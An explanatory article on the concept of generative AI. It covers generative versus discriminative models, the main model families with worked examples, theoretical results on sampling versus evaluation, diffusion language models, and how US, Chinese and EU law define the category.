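# What "Generative AI" Means as a Category and Where Its Limits Lie

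## What is a generative model, and what is it contrasted with?

Generative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with systems that learn from examples and produce new material resembling them, such as text, images, audio, video, computer code or molecular structures. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, are the best-known examples. The word "generative" comes from statistics, where it describes what a model learns about its data and is usually contrasted with "discriminative".

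The label "generative" fits some current systems awkwardly. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can operate a computer. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists uses such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, installing software and troubleshooting problems. The model scored 72.6%, counting partial credit, on the OSWorld 2.0 set of computer tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. A user who asks it to update a customer record wants the record corrected, and may never read any text the model wrote. Such systems raise questions about what the category "generative" contains, where generating stops and some other activity begins, and how capable systems built this way can become.

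### Joint and conditional probability

A generative model captures the joint probability p(x, y), where x is a piece of data, such as an email or a photograph, and y is a label that someone might attach to it. This is the probability that the data and the label occur together. If there are no labels, the model captures p(x). A discriminative model captures only p(y | x), the probability of the label given the data. *Background*, a page from one of Google's machine learning courses, defines both kinds of model this way.

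For example, a mailbox might hold 100 emails, 40 of them spam. The word "prize" appears in 30 of the spam emails and in 6 of the other 60.

| | Contains "prize" | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not spam | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

A discriminative spam filter needs just two numbers from this table. An email with "prize" in it is spam with probability 30/36, about 0.83, and an email without it is spam with probability 10/64, about 0.16. A generative filter stores the share of spam (0.4) and how often the word occurs in each class (0.75 in spam, 0.1 elsewhere). Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the data given the label into the probability of the label given the data, then leads to the same answer:

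p(spam | prize) = (0.4 × 0.75) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.30 / 0.36 = 30/36

The two models filter email identically, but the generative one can also generate new emails. It labels an email spam with probability 0.4 and, if it is spam, includes "prize" with probability 0.75. Each generated email consists only of a label and the presence or absence of that one word. Over many draws, the generated emails match the proportions of the real mailbox. The discriminative filter cannot do this, because its two numbers don't specify how common the word is. A second mailbox, with 360 emails that mention a prize (300 of them spam) and 64 that don't (10 of them spam), would yield the same two numbers, although "prize" appears in 85% of its emails rather than 36%.

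When the data are photographs rather than a single word, generating them is much harder than classifying them. In Google's example, a model that only has to separate sailboats from everything else can rely on a few telltale patterns. To generate pictures of boats, a model has to capture many correlations that the classifier can ignore, such as the fact that boats tend to appear near water.

### Which kind makes the better classifier

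*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) is the classic statement of the trade-off between the two approaches. Ng and Jordan disputed the long-prevailing view that anyone who wanted labels should learn only p(y | x). The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had argued for solving the classification problem directly, without solving a more general problem as an intermediate step.

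They compared two simple methods. Naive Bayes, which is generative, estimates how often each feature occurs within each class, treats the features as independent once the class is known, and applies Bayes' rule as above. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, fits a weight for each feature to get the labels right. Both produce linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and check which side of a threshold the total falls on.

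With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because both produce linear classifiers and logistic regression converges on the best one. With limited data, naive Bayes can do better. Logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n, the number of features, while for naive Bayes a number proportional to log n can be enough. Each naive Bayes parameter is a proportion found by counting, and the chance that any one of them is badly off shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so a modest number of extra examples is enough to keep many more parameters accurate at once. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the linear requirement by 1,000 and the logarithmic one by 2. The logarithmic result assumes that the weighted total seldom lands close to the threshold, where even small parameter errors can change the label. This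 assumption is plausible when most features carry some information about the class.

Ng and Jordan then ran both methods on 15 public datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. The results mostly matched the prediction. Naive Bayes did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up as the number grew, often overtaking it. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on small datasets that presumably had too few examples for it to do so.

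It is less clear how far this extends beyond linear models. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note that Xue and Titterington challenged the original findings in 2008, and they repeat the comparison with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They trained networks from scratch on nine text datasets, using from 128 examples to the full set. Their results suggest that the trade-off is real but depends on the size of the model. Among 12-layer networks, the generative classifiers did better with little data and their advantage shrank as data grew, much as the 2001 paper would predict. Among one-layer networks, every method was close to random with little data, and only the discriminative one kept improving as data grew. With plentiful data, the best 12-layer network was one trained to fill in blanked-out words, which doesn't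 fit neatly into either category and which Kasa and colleagues class as "pseudo-generative".

Generative training may also help classifiers avoid misleading shortcuts in the data. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, contains very few blond men, so a discriminative model trained to recognise blond hair can score well by treating "man" as evidence of "not blond". Once that shortcut fits most of the examples, further training does little to make the model learn about hair. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, including the hair. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on five benchmarks that measure accuracy on rare groups or in unfamiliar settings, and the generative classifiers came first on all five. The margins varied widely. On CelebA, the generative model reached 69.4% accuracy on the group it classified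 worst, against 68.9% for the best discriminative model. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the figures were 79.4% and 32.9%.

On the one text benchmark, the generative model's ordinary accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 90.6% for a standard discriminative model. Resistance to shortcuts also does not extend to every kind of disturbance. When Kasa and colleagues deleted words at random, their 12-layer left-to-right generative classifier lost a tenth of its score once about 38% of the text was gone, while the discriminative one did not lose that much until 51% was gone.

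### What the textbooks mean by "generative"

In all of this work the goal was to assign a label, and nobody had much use for the new emails or portraits that a generative classifier could in principle produce. In generative AI, the goal is to produce new material. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) collects definitions from both perspectives. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning* defines a generative model as a joint probability distribution p(x) over objects of some kind, and adds that creating new samples is one of its main goals. To control the output, Murphy uses a conditional version, p(x | c), where c might be a written prompt. Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* defines generative models by their output, as models that synthesise new examples whose statistics are similar to those of the training data, and only some of these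 models define a probability distribution.

Tewari identifies five recurring elements in these textbook definitions and two popular accounts. A generative system needs training data, and its output is both similar to that data and new, meaning that it does not duplicate the training set. The output can come in several media, and the user may have some control over it. Similarity and novelty trade off against each other. A program that returned random training examples would match the data perfectly but produce nothing new, while one that emitted random characters would produce new output that did not resemble the data. Useful systems fall between these extremes, but neither textbook definition specifies where.

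Probability is not among the five. Generative adversarial networks, one family of generative model, turn random noise into images without computing how probable an image is. Google also allows that a discriminative classifier can assign labels without probabilities.

Producing samples and computing probabilities are separate abilities, and either can be easy when the other is hard. Tewari illustrates this with a result by Kearns and colleagues about circuits built from OR gates, which output 1 if any of their inputs is 1. Running such a circuit once on random bits produces a sample. Computing the probability of a particular output requires counting the input patterns that produce it, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method can do this for the whole class of circuits. Naor constructed the opposite case, where anyone can compute the probability of a given outcome,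 but producing a new valid one is believed to be infeasible without a secret key. To cover both cases, a workable definition is that a generative model learns how data are distributed, or at least how to sample from that distribution.

### Text as a chain of predictions

Language models do compute probabilities. They work on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one, and they rely on the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole text into a product:

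p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This identity holds for any sequence. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one element at a time, conditioning each element on those before it. To generate text, it draws a first token from its distribution, then a second given the first, and continues until the text is complete.

Each factor in the product has the form p(y | x), with the text so far as the data x and the next token as the label y. Each step on its own is therefore the kind of prediction a discriminative model makes, and only the whole chain is a model of text. Google counts next-word predictors as generative because they can assign a probability to a sequence of words. The contrast is blurrier than the mailbox example suggested, and prompts blur it further, because "generative" describes what a model learned and doesn't reliably indicate the task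 it is doing. For example, someone who pastes an email into a chatbot and asks whether it is spam gets a classification, which the model delivers by generating a word or two.

The chain rule also provides the standard measure of how well a language model predicts. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The text as a whole then had probability 0.0625, or one in 16. Longer texts tend to get smaller probabilities, so researchers take an average per token. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities:

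perplexity = (2 × 4 × 2)^(1/3) = 16^(1/3) ≈ 2.52

The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time. The natural logarithm of this figure is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss. It is the average negative log probability of the tokens: (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.693) / 3 ≈ 0.92. Lower is better on both scales, and a single token that the model considered very unlikely can raise both sharply. If the middle token had received a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would have been about 7.4. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, but it does not directly measure whether the model's own writing is true or useful.

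### From base model to agent

Large language models use a neural network to compute the probabilities of the next token. Counting what follows each sequence of tokens is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every possible pair would need 2.5 billion rows, and two tokens is very little context. In virtually all large language models, the network is a transformer, a design in which each position in the text can draw on information from the others. Transformers have extended the usable context to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

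IEEE's overview *Generative AI* describes training in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a very large body of data, and the result is called the base model. Post-training covers everything done afterwards to shape how the base model behaves. Developers typically fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. A base model fits the statistical definition closely, since it estimates how text is distributed. A post-trained model still samples from a distribution, but its developers have deliberately moved that distribution away from the training text and towards outputs that earn reward. According to Tewari, there is little theoretical understanding of this staged process.

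A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Sometimes a prompt is enough to elicit one, and adding "let's think step by step" can make a model much better at reasoning problems. The chain rule still applies in the same way, because the reasoning is just more tokens that the answer depends on.

An agent is a model run in a loop, in which software carries out the model's outputs as actions and feeds the results back to it. AgentWiki describes the loop for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model that operates computers. The model receives a screenshot, chooses and issues a mouse or keyboard command, observes the result and repeats the process. The same arrangement can control other machines. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot for ten household and industrial tasks. The models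 wrote code to direct the robot, and a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model released in September, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It is hard to say how much of such a result is due to the generative model. In another experiment Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra controlled physical robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright, and better control software raised its success rate from 5 in 10 to 10 in 10 with no change to the model.

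## How do the main kinds of generative model work?

Most generative models belong to one of five families: autoregressive models, variational autoencoders, normalizing flows, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models. All five now use neural networks, and training adjusts the network's parameters to improve a numerical objective. The families differ in that objective and in how the trained network produces something new. The formulas here follow Tewari, who surveys all five.

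A toy dataset makes the main kinds of generative model easier to compare. Each image has two pixels, with 1 for white, −1 for black and numbers in between for greys. Half of the images are all white, (1, 1), and half are all black, (−1, −1). A good generative model has to give both pixels in an image the same colour. A program that chose each pixel with a separate coin flip would get the share of white pixels right, but half of its images would contain one pixel of each colour, which never happens in the data.

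### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model makes the pixels agree by choosing them in order. On the toy data, it gives the first pixel a 0.5 chance of being white, and then gives the second pixel the same colour with probability 1. Training minimises the log-perplexity, here for a sequence of T elements:

−(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

During training, the network predicts each element from the real ones before it, so a transformer can predict every position in a text at once. During generation, it must rely on its own earlier outputs. This mismatch, known as exposure bias, can make the output worse.

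A decoding rule turns the predicted probabilities into a choice of token. Suppose four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Random sampling draws from all four, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. At a level of 0.9, it keeps the first three. Every rule except random sampling changes the distribution, so the text no longer follows the probabilities the model learned.

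### Variational autoencoders

To generate an image, a variational autoencoder (VAE) draws a short list of random numbers, called the code z, from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). A network called the decoder then turns z into an image. On the toy data, a trained decoder might turn positive codes into white images and negative codes into black ones. The pixels in each image match because they all come from the same code.

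Training is harder, because the probability of an image is an average over every code that could have produced it, and no practical method computes that average exactly. VAEs therefore add a second network, the encoder, which takes a training image x and outputs a distribution q(z | x) over the codes likely to have produced it. Training maximises

average of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The average runs over codes drawn from the encoder, and p(x | z) is the probability the decoder gives to the original image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the codes close to the standard normal that the model draws from when it generates images. The total cannot exceed log p(x), so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It equals log p(x)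 only if the encoder's distribution over codes matches the model's true distribution over codes given the image, p(z | x).

The two terms conflict. If the second makes the codes for white and black images overlap, the decoder has to produce one output for a code that could stand for either. Under the usual squared-error scoring, the best output is the average of the two, which is grey. VAEs generate samples quickly, but their output has often looked worse than that of other model families.

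### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow also starts with random numbers, but it transforms them with a function f that can be run backwards. This makes it possible to compute exact probability densities:

p(x) = p_z(f⁻¹(x)) × |det Df⁻¹(x)|

Here f⁻¹(x) is the random input that would have produced x, and p_z is the known density of the inputs. The last factor is the determinant of a matrix of derivatives, which measures how much f⁻¹ shrinks or stretches space around x. For example, let f(z) = 2z + 3, where z is a single number. The output x = 5 comes from z = 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. Since f doubles lengths, the density at x is half of 0.242, or 0.121.

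Training maximises the sum of log p(x) over the training data, and the model generates by drawing z and applying f. Designing f is hard because every layer must be invertible, with a determinant that is quick to compute, and z must have as many numbers as x. These requirements limit which distributions a flow can represent well. For example, a smooth invertible function cannot split one connected region of inputs into two separate regions, so a flow that had learned the toy data would still leave some probability on the greys between white and black.

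### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, doesn't compute probabilities for its images at all. A generator G turns random input z into an image, and a second network, the discriminator D, outputs its estimate of the probability that an image is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

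Training adjusts D to raise this total and G to lower it. If G produces exactly the right distribution, the best D can do is output 1/2 for every image.

Suppose instead that the generator produces only white images. White images then make up half of the real data and all of the generated data, so the best discriminator gives them a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3 of being real. It gives black images a probability of 1, so training pushes the generator towards black. If the generator switches to only black images, the discriminator adjusts and training pushes the generator back towards white. These alternating updates can be unstable, and the generator can get stuck on a narrow range of outputs, which is known as mode collapse. GANs nonetheless became popular for images because their samples looked more realistic than those of VAEs and flows.

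### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The forward process, which involves no learning, mixes a training image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

The step number t runs from 1 up to the noisiest step, and ε has one standard normal number per pixel. The quantity ᾱ_t controls how much of the image is left. It falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, usually over hundreds of steps, but three are enough for the toy data. Take the white image (1, 1) and the noise ε = (0.5, −1.5):

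| Step t | Weight on image | Weight on noise | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | (1.10, −0.10) |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | (1.00, −0.60) |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.96 | (0.76, −1.16) |

In training, the network receives a noisy image and its step number, and outputs ε_θ(x_t, t), an estimate of the noise. Training minimizes the average squared error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². If the network's estimate were (0.3, −1.1), the error would be 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. This objective comes from an ELBO like the VAE's, with the weights on the steps dropped.

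Generation runs the process in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step the sampler computes

x_t₋₁ = (1/√α_t) × [x_t − (β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t)) × ε_θ(x_t, t)] + fresh noise

where β_t is the share of noise that the forward process mixed in at step t, and α_t = 1 − β_t. In words, the sampler subtracts part of the estimated noise, scales the result back up and adds a smaller dose of new noise. An estimate of the noise also implies an estimate of the clean image. With a perfectly trained network and a random start of (0.90, −0.30), one run on the toy data goes like this:

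| Step t | Current image | Implied clean image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.90, −0.30) | (0.18, 0.18) |
| 2 | (0.68, 0.66) | (0.85, 0.85) |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.89) | (1.00, 1.00) |

The last step adds no fresh noise and outputs (1.00, 1.00), a white image. At the start, the noise made a white image only about 59% likely, so the best estimate was a grey average of white and black. Stopping there would have produced an image unlike anything in the data. Over the later steps, the estimate moved from grey to white, but different fresh noise in those steps could have led to a black image instead.

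Training is stable, and the samples match or surpass those of GANs, but running the network hundreds of times is slow. Researchers have cut the number of steps considerably. One recent method, the flow map, trains a network to approximate the result of the whole denoising procedure in one or a few steps. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes the method's spread during 2025.

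### How the families compare

| Family | Where randomness enters | Probability of an item | Sampling | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | At each element, when one is drawn | Exact | Slow, one network pass per element | Errors carry into later elements |
| VAE | Mainly at the start, as a random code | Lower bound | Fast, one pass | Blurred or averaged output |
| Normalizing flow | At the start | Exact density | Usually fast, one pass | Invertible layers limit what it can represent |
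| GAN | At the start | None | Fast, one pass | Unstable training, mode collapse |
| Diffusion | At the start and usually at each step | Usually a bound | Slow, many passes | Poor output when the steps are too few |

### Sampling and evaluating are different tasks

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) made the distinction between producing samples and computing probabilities precise. It defines a generator as a circuit that turns random bits into samples, and an evaluator as a circuit that takes an item and outputs its probability. Given unlimited time, either can be used to do the other's job. For example, one could find an item's probability by running the generator on every possible string of random bits and calculating the share that produce that item. With 100 random bits, that would take about 10³⁰ runs.

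The main example Kearns and colleagues use is the OR-gate circuits described earlier, in which each output bit depends on a few random input bits and different outputs can share inputs. They used a known counting problem to show that evaluation is hard. The formula "(a or b) and (b or c)" is true for 5 of the 8 settings of a, b and c, but counting the settings that make a large formula of this type true is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that are easy to check. They built circuits in which the probability of one particular output, multiplied by a known constant, equals the share of settings that make such a formula true, so an efficient evaluator would solve the counting problem. The result assumes that #P-complete problems have no circuits of polynomial size, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

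Even so, an algorithm can learn to generate from these distributions exactly, as long as each output depends on few inputs. An output that is 0 in one sample out of eight must have three inputs, because an OR is 0 only when all its inputs are 0. Two outputs with two inputs each will both be 0 one time in sixteen if their inputs are separate, and one time in eight if they share one. Comparing small groups of outputs this way reveals how the whole circuit is wired.

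Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes the opposite case, in which finding even an approximate generator is infeasible. The result assumes that nobody can efficiently invert a certain function without a secret key. Digital signatures help show how this is possible, since anyone can check a signature but only the key holder can produce one.

In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) study a learner that sees random valid items, such as working Python programs, and must produce a sampler for the whole set of valid items. They prove that this can be infeasible even when several related tasks are easy, including finding a rule that fits any given set of labelled examples and sampling exactly from a known rule. Their proof uses signatures directly and assumes that a certain kind of secure signature scheme exists. With unlimited computing time, a modest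 number of examples is enough for any class of rules that is simple in the standard statistical sense.

Generating labelled examples can also be easier than labelling given inputs, which complicates the contrast between generative and discriminative models. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) constructs rules f for which a learner can efficiently generate pairs (x, f(x)), although no efficient learner can predict f(x) from x much better than a coin flip. The construction assumes that one-way permutations exist, which are scrambling functions that are easy to compute and hard to undo. A generator can choose the unscrambled input, read off the label and then scramble the input to get x, whereas a classifier receives only x.

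*Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* (Xiao, 2010) proved that if learning to classify is hard for one class of rules, then learning to generate is hard for some other, possibly richer, class. This is compatible with the result above because the two classes can differ. All the distributions in these proofs are artificial, and none of the results establishes that ordinary text or photographs are hard in the same way.

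### Which families lead in 2026

Most text generation is still autoregressive. Dieleman, a research scientist at DeepMind, describes modern language models as autoregressive, and GPT, Claude and Qwen all generate text this way. Diffusion became the dominant method for generating images, audio and video in the early 2020s, and that success led researchers to try it on text.

For molecules, the choice of family has depended more on how the molecule is represented. For example, Junction Tree VAE generates molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds, ProGen generates protein sequences autoregressively, and RFdiffusion generates three-dimensional protein structures. Vocabulary size also matters. One variant of diffusion, which keeps every intermediate state a valid set of probabilities, has worked poorly for language, which has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Dieleman, it has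 worked better in biology, where DNA has 4 letters and proteins have about 22.

### Diffusion language models

Adding noise can change a pixel's colour slightly, but there is no obvious way to change a word slightly. Some diffusion language models convert tokens to lists of numbers and add noise to those. More commonly, they replace whole tokens with either a blank called a mask or random words. In the masked version, training hides a random share of the tokens, and the network predicts them from the visible ones on both sides. Training uses the same log loss as autoregressive models, applied to the hidden positions. To generate text, the model starts with a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several passes.

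Text diffusion is attractive because it can be faster than autoregressive generation. An autoregressive model serving a single user must read its parameters from memory for every token, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model that works on 256 tokens at once. It starts with random tokens and turns them into text in about 12 passes, or roughly 20 tokens per pass. In a stylised example from the report, a two-word text changes from "blue moon" to "dark cloud" and then to "red sunset".

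This speed can reduce quality, as the two-pixel images show. If both pixels are masked, each is equally likely to be white or black. A model that fills in both in one pass has to choose them independently, so it produces a mixed image half the time. Filling them in one at a time solves the problem but takes two passes. Text models face the same trade-off on a larger scale. *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* (The Decoder) reports that in Google's benchmarks, DiffusionGemma produced 1,107 tokens per second, against 303 for the autoregressive Gemma 4 of the same size, but scored lower on every quality test.

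*Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that how diffusion models compare with autoregressive ones varies widely by task. Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, solved 75% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8% for the autoregressive Qwen3-8B. A Sudoku solution has to satisfy all the puzzle's constraints at once, which may suit a method that can fill in the cells in any order. On school mathematics problems, Dream scored 78% and Qwen3-8B 87%. Dream used about 1,200 times as much computation to generate the mathematics answers, because it processed the full text again at every step. Models that apply diffusion to one short block at a time, working from left to right, avoid most of this extra computation.

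According to a widely cited 2025 estimate, diffusion language models also need 16 times as much training computation as autoregressive models to predict text equally well. To check this, Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models for *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). They found a similar figure, 17.8, using the older scoring method, which assumes that a model fills in tokens in random order. In practice, these models start with the tokens they are most confident about. When Wang and colleagues scored the same models in that order, the figure fell to 12.8, so about a third of the gap was due to measurement.

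Changes to the design narrowed the gap further, to 7.8 with blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 with blocks of 4. This may not count as diffusion catching up, since a model with blocks of one token would be autoregressive. The gap has also been shrinking for models that add noise to lists of numbers. Dieleman cites a 2023 estimate of 64 times, while *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively* puts it at 20 times for an updated version of the same model.

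With enough training, a diffusion language model can match an autoregressive one at small scale. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* reports that iLLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch, averaged 63.9 points as a base model, against 63.3 for the autoregressive Qwen2.5 7B. After post-training, Qwen2.5 led 77.1 to 67.1. iLLaDA's developers attribute this gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received and their model did not. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so the comparison does not show that diffusion models are close to the best language models of 2026.

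### Predictors inside the generators

These generators also use prediction tasks other than next-token prediction. A GAN's discriminator is a classifier with two classes, real and generated, and developers can discard it after training. A diffusion model for images solves a regression problem, which means it predicts numbers, in this case the noise in each pixel. The system is generative because it uses these predictions to produce new items and developers trained it to do so.

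The label doesn't identify a particular network design either. Google made DiffusionGemma by further training Gemma 4, an autoregressive transformer, to remove noise. This training used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training. DiffusionGemma can still generate text one token at a time, with only slightly worse results, so a developer can choose between the two methods for each request.

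## How do laws and official bodies define generative AI?

Most legal definitions of generative AI define it by what a system produces, and some also by how the model relates to its data. They do not depend on which family a model belongs to. The European Union attaches several duties to a different category, models that can perform many kinds of task, and treats the ability to generate language as evidence that a model belongs there. All of these approaches cover ChatGPT, but they classify less typical systems differently, such as a program that predicts protein structures or a language model that can only answer yes or no.

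### The American wording

President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, *Executive Order 14110*, described generative AI as models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate "derived synthetic content", such as images, video, audio and text. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its wording remains in state law.

The definition requires a model to imitate the structure of some data in order to make new content. The generative spam filter from the mailbox example doesn't qualify, because it models how often "prize" occurs but uses this only to sort email. A program that inserts numbers into fixed sentences does make new content, but it doesn't qualify either, because a programmer wrote the sentences and the program learned nothing from data.

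New York repeated the phrase almost word for word in a law on AI companions, which are systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship with a user. The law also covers AI companions that aren't generative. Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), a companion may use "artificial intelligence, generative artificial intelligence, and/or emotional recognition algorithms". To count as a companion, a system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

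California changed the wording more. *Government Code section 11549.64*, as reproduced by Public.Law, covers any AI system that can generate synthetic content that "emulates the structure and characteristics of the system's training data". Replacing "input data" with "training data" removes an ambiguity, because engineers also use "input" for whatever a user gives a finished model. For example, an image upscaler's output very closely emulates the image a user gives it.

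California also changed the definition so that the generated content emulates the data, whereas in the federal order and New York's definition the model does. A court applying California's definition would compare a system's output with its training data and could ignore how the model works. The statute doesn't specify how close the resemblance must be, which matters for post-trained models. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may write programs quite unlike most of the code it learned from, but they would still share that code's syntax and conventions, which is probably enough to meet the definition.

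The state's AI Transparency Act, which deals with disclosing that content came from AI, uses nearly the same definition. As of May 2025, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1* limited "covered providers" to those whose generative systems were publicly accessible in California and had more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. This excludes spam filters of any size, because they aren't generative, as well as new image generators with only a few thousand users.

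On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which renames the broader category of artificial intelligence. It tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their non-statutory documents. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in the existing statute, except where other law provides otherwise. That statute, *§ 9401. Definitions* on GovInfo, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The agencies' new term therefore includes spam filters, which predict whether an email is spam.

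The order may also change the legal definition. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress can enact. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" on agency websites, and reported that California's governor has told state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

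### China's interim measures

China regulates generative AI as a service to the public. Seven government bodies issued its interim measures in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. Article 2 of the measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) covers anyone who uses the technology to offer generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service are exempt.

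An official question-and-answer document, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, defines generative AI as models and related technologies that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video. The definition does not require the output to resemble any data.

The draft of April 2023 was broader, covering technology that generates content from algorithms, models or rules, according to Han Kun Law Offices' comparison of the draft and final versions, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). The program that inserts numbers into fixed sentences would have counted, since it follows rules. The final text kept only "models and related technologies". It also dropped code from the list of outputs, but the list is open-ended, so a service that writes code for the public is still likely to be covered.

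### Marking duties in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act does not define generative AI, although its preamble mentions "large generative AI models". Article 50 comes closest to a definition. It requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it came from AI. This duty applies to any AI system that produces such output, whatever its size or method of generation.

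Several kinds of output are exempt from the EU's marking duty. The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* gives standard editing, such as correcting spelling, as one example. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes two more possible exemptions in guidelines that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. One is for strictly technical industrial output that a few professionals see and that never leaves the company. The other is for some live content that people consume immediately, if marking it isn't feasible and they know that AI made it. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market.

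### How the Commission identifies a general-purpose model

Providers of "general-purpose AI models" have a separate set of duties. They must document how they built the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties, but not from the last two.

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of other systems. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market. Models still in research and development don't count until they reach the market.

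It is hard to check whether a model meets this definition, so the Commission offers an easier test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It considered a precise list of required tasks infeasible. Instead, it presumes that a model is general-purpose if the model meets two conditions:

- Its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform on numbers.
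- It can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

Text includes code, and audio includes speech.

The compute threshold comes from the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general. Compute combines both quantities. For many transformer language models, a good approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

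By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP after estimating the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size, though the estimates vary considerably. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, falls below the threshold at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with only 600 million parameters exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

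Another of the eight, an image diffusion model with 1 billion parameters, is very close to the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission multiplied the model's 200,000 hours of processor time by the chip's top speed and assumed that the chips ran at 50% of that speed on average. This gives about 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, but assuming 45% would give 0.97 × 10²³. The guidelines allow a 30% margin of error in such estimates, so whether the presumption applies to a model near the threshold can depend on the assumptions used.

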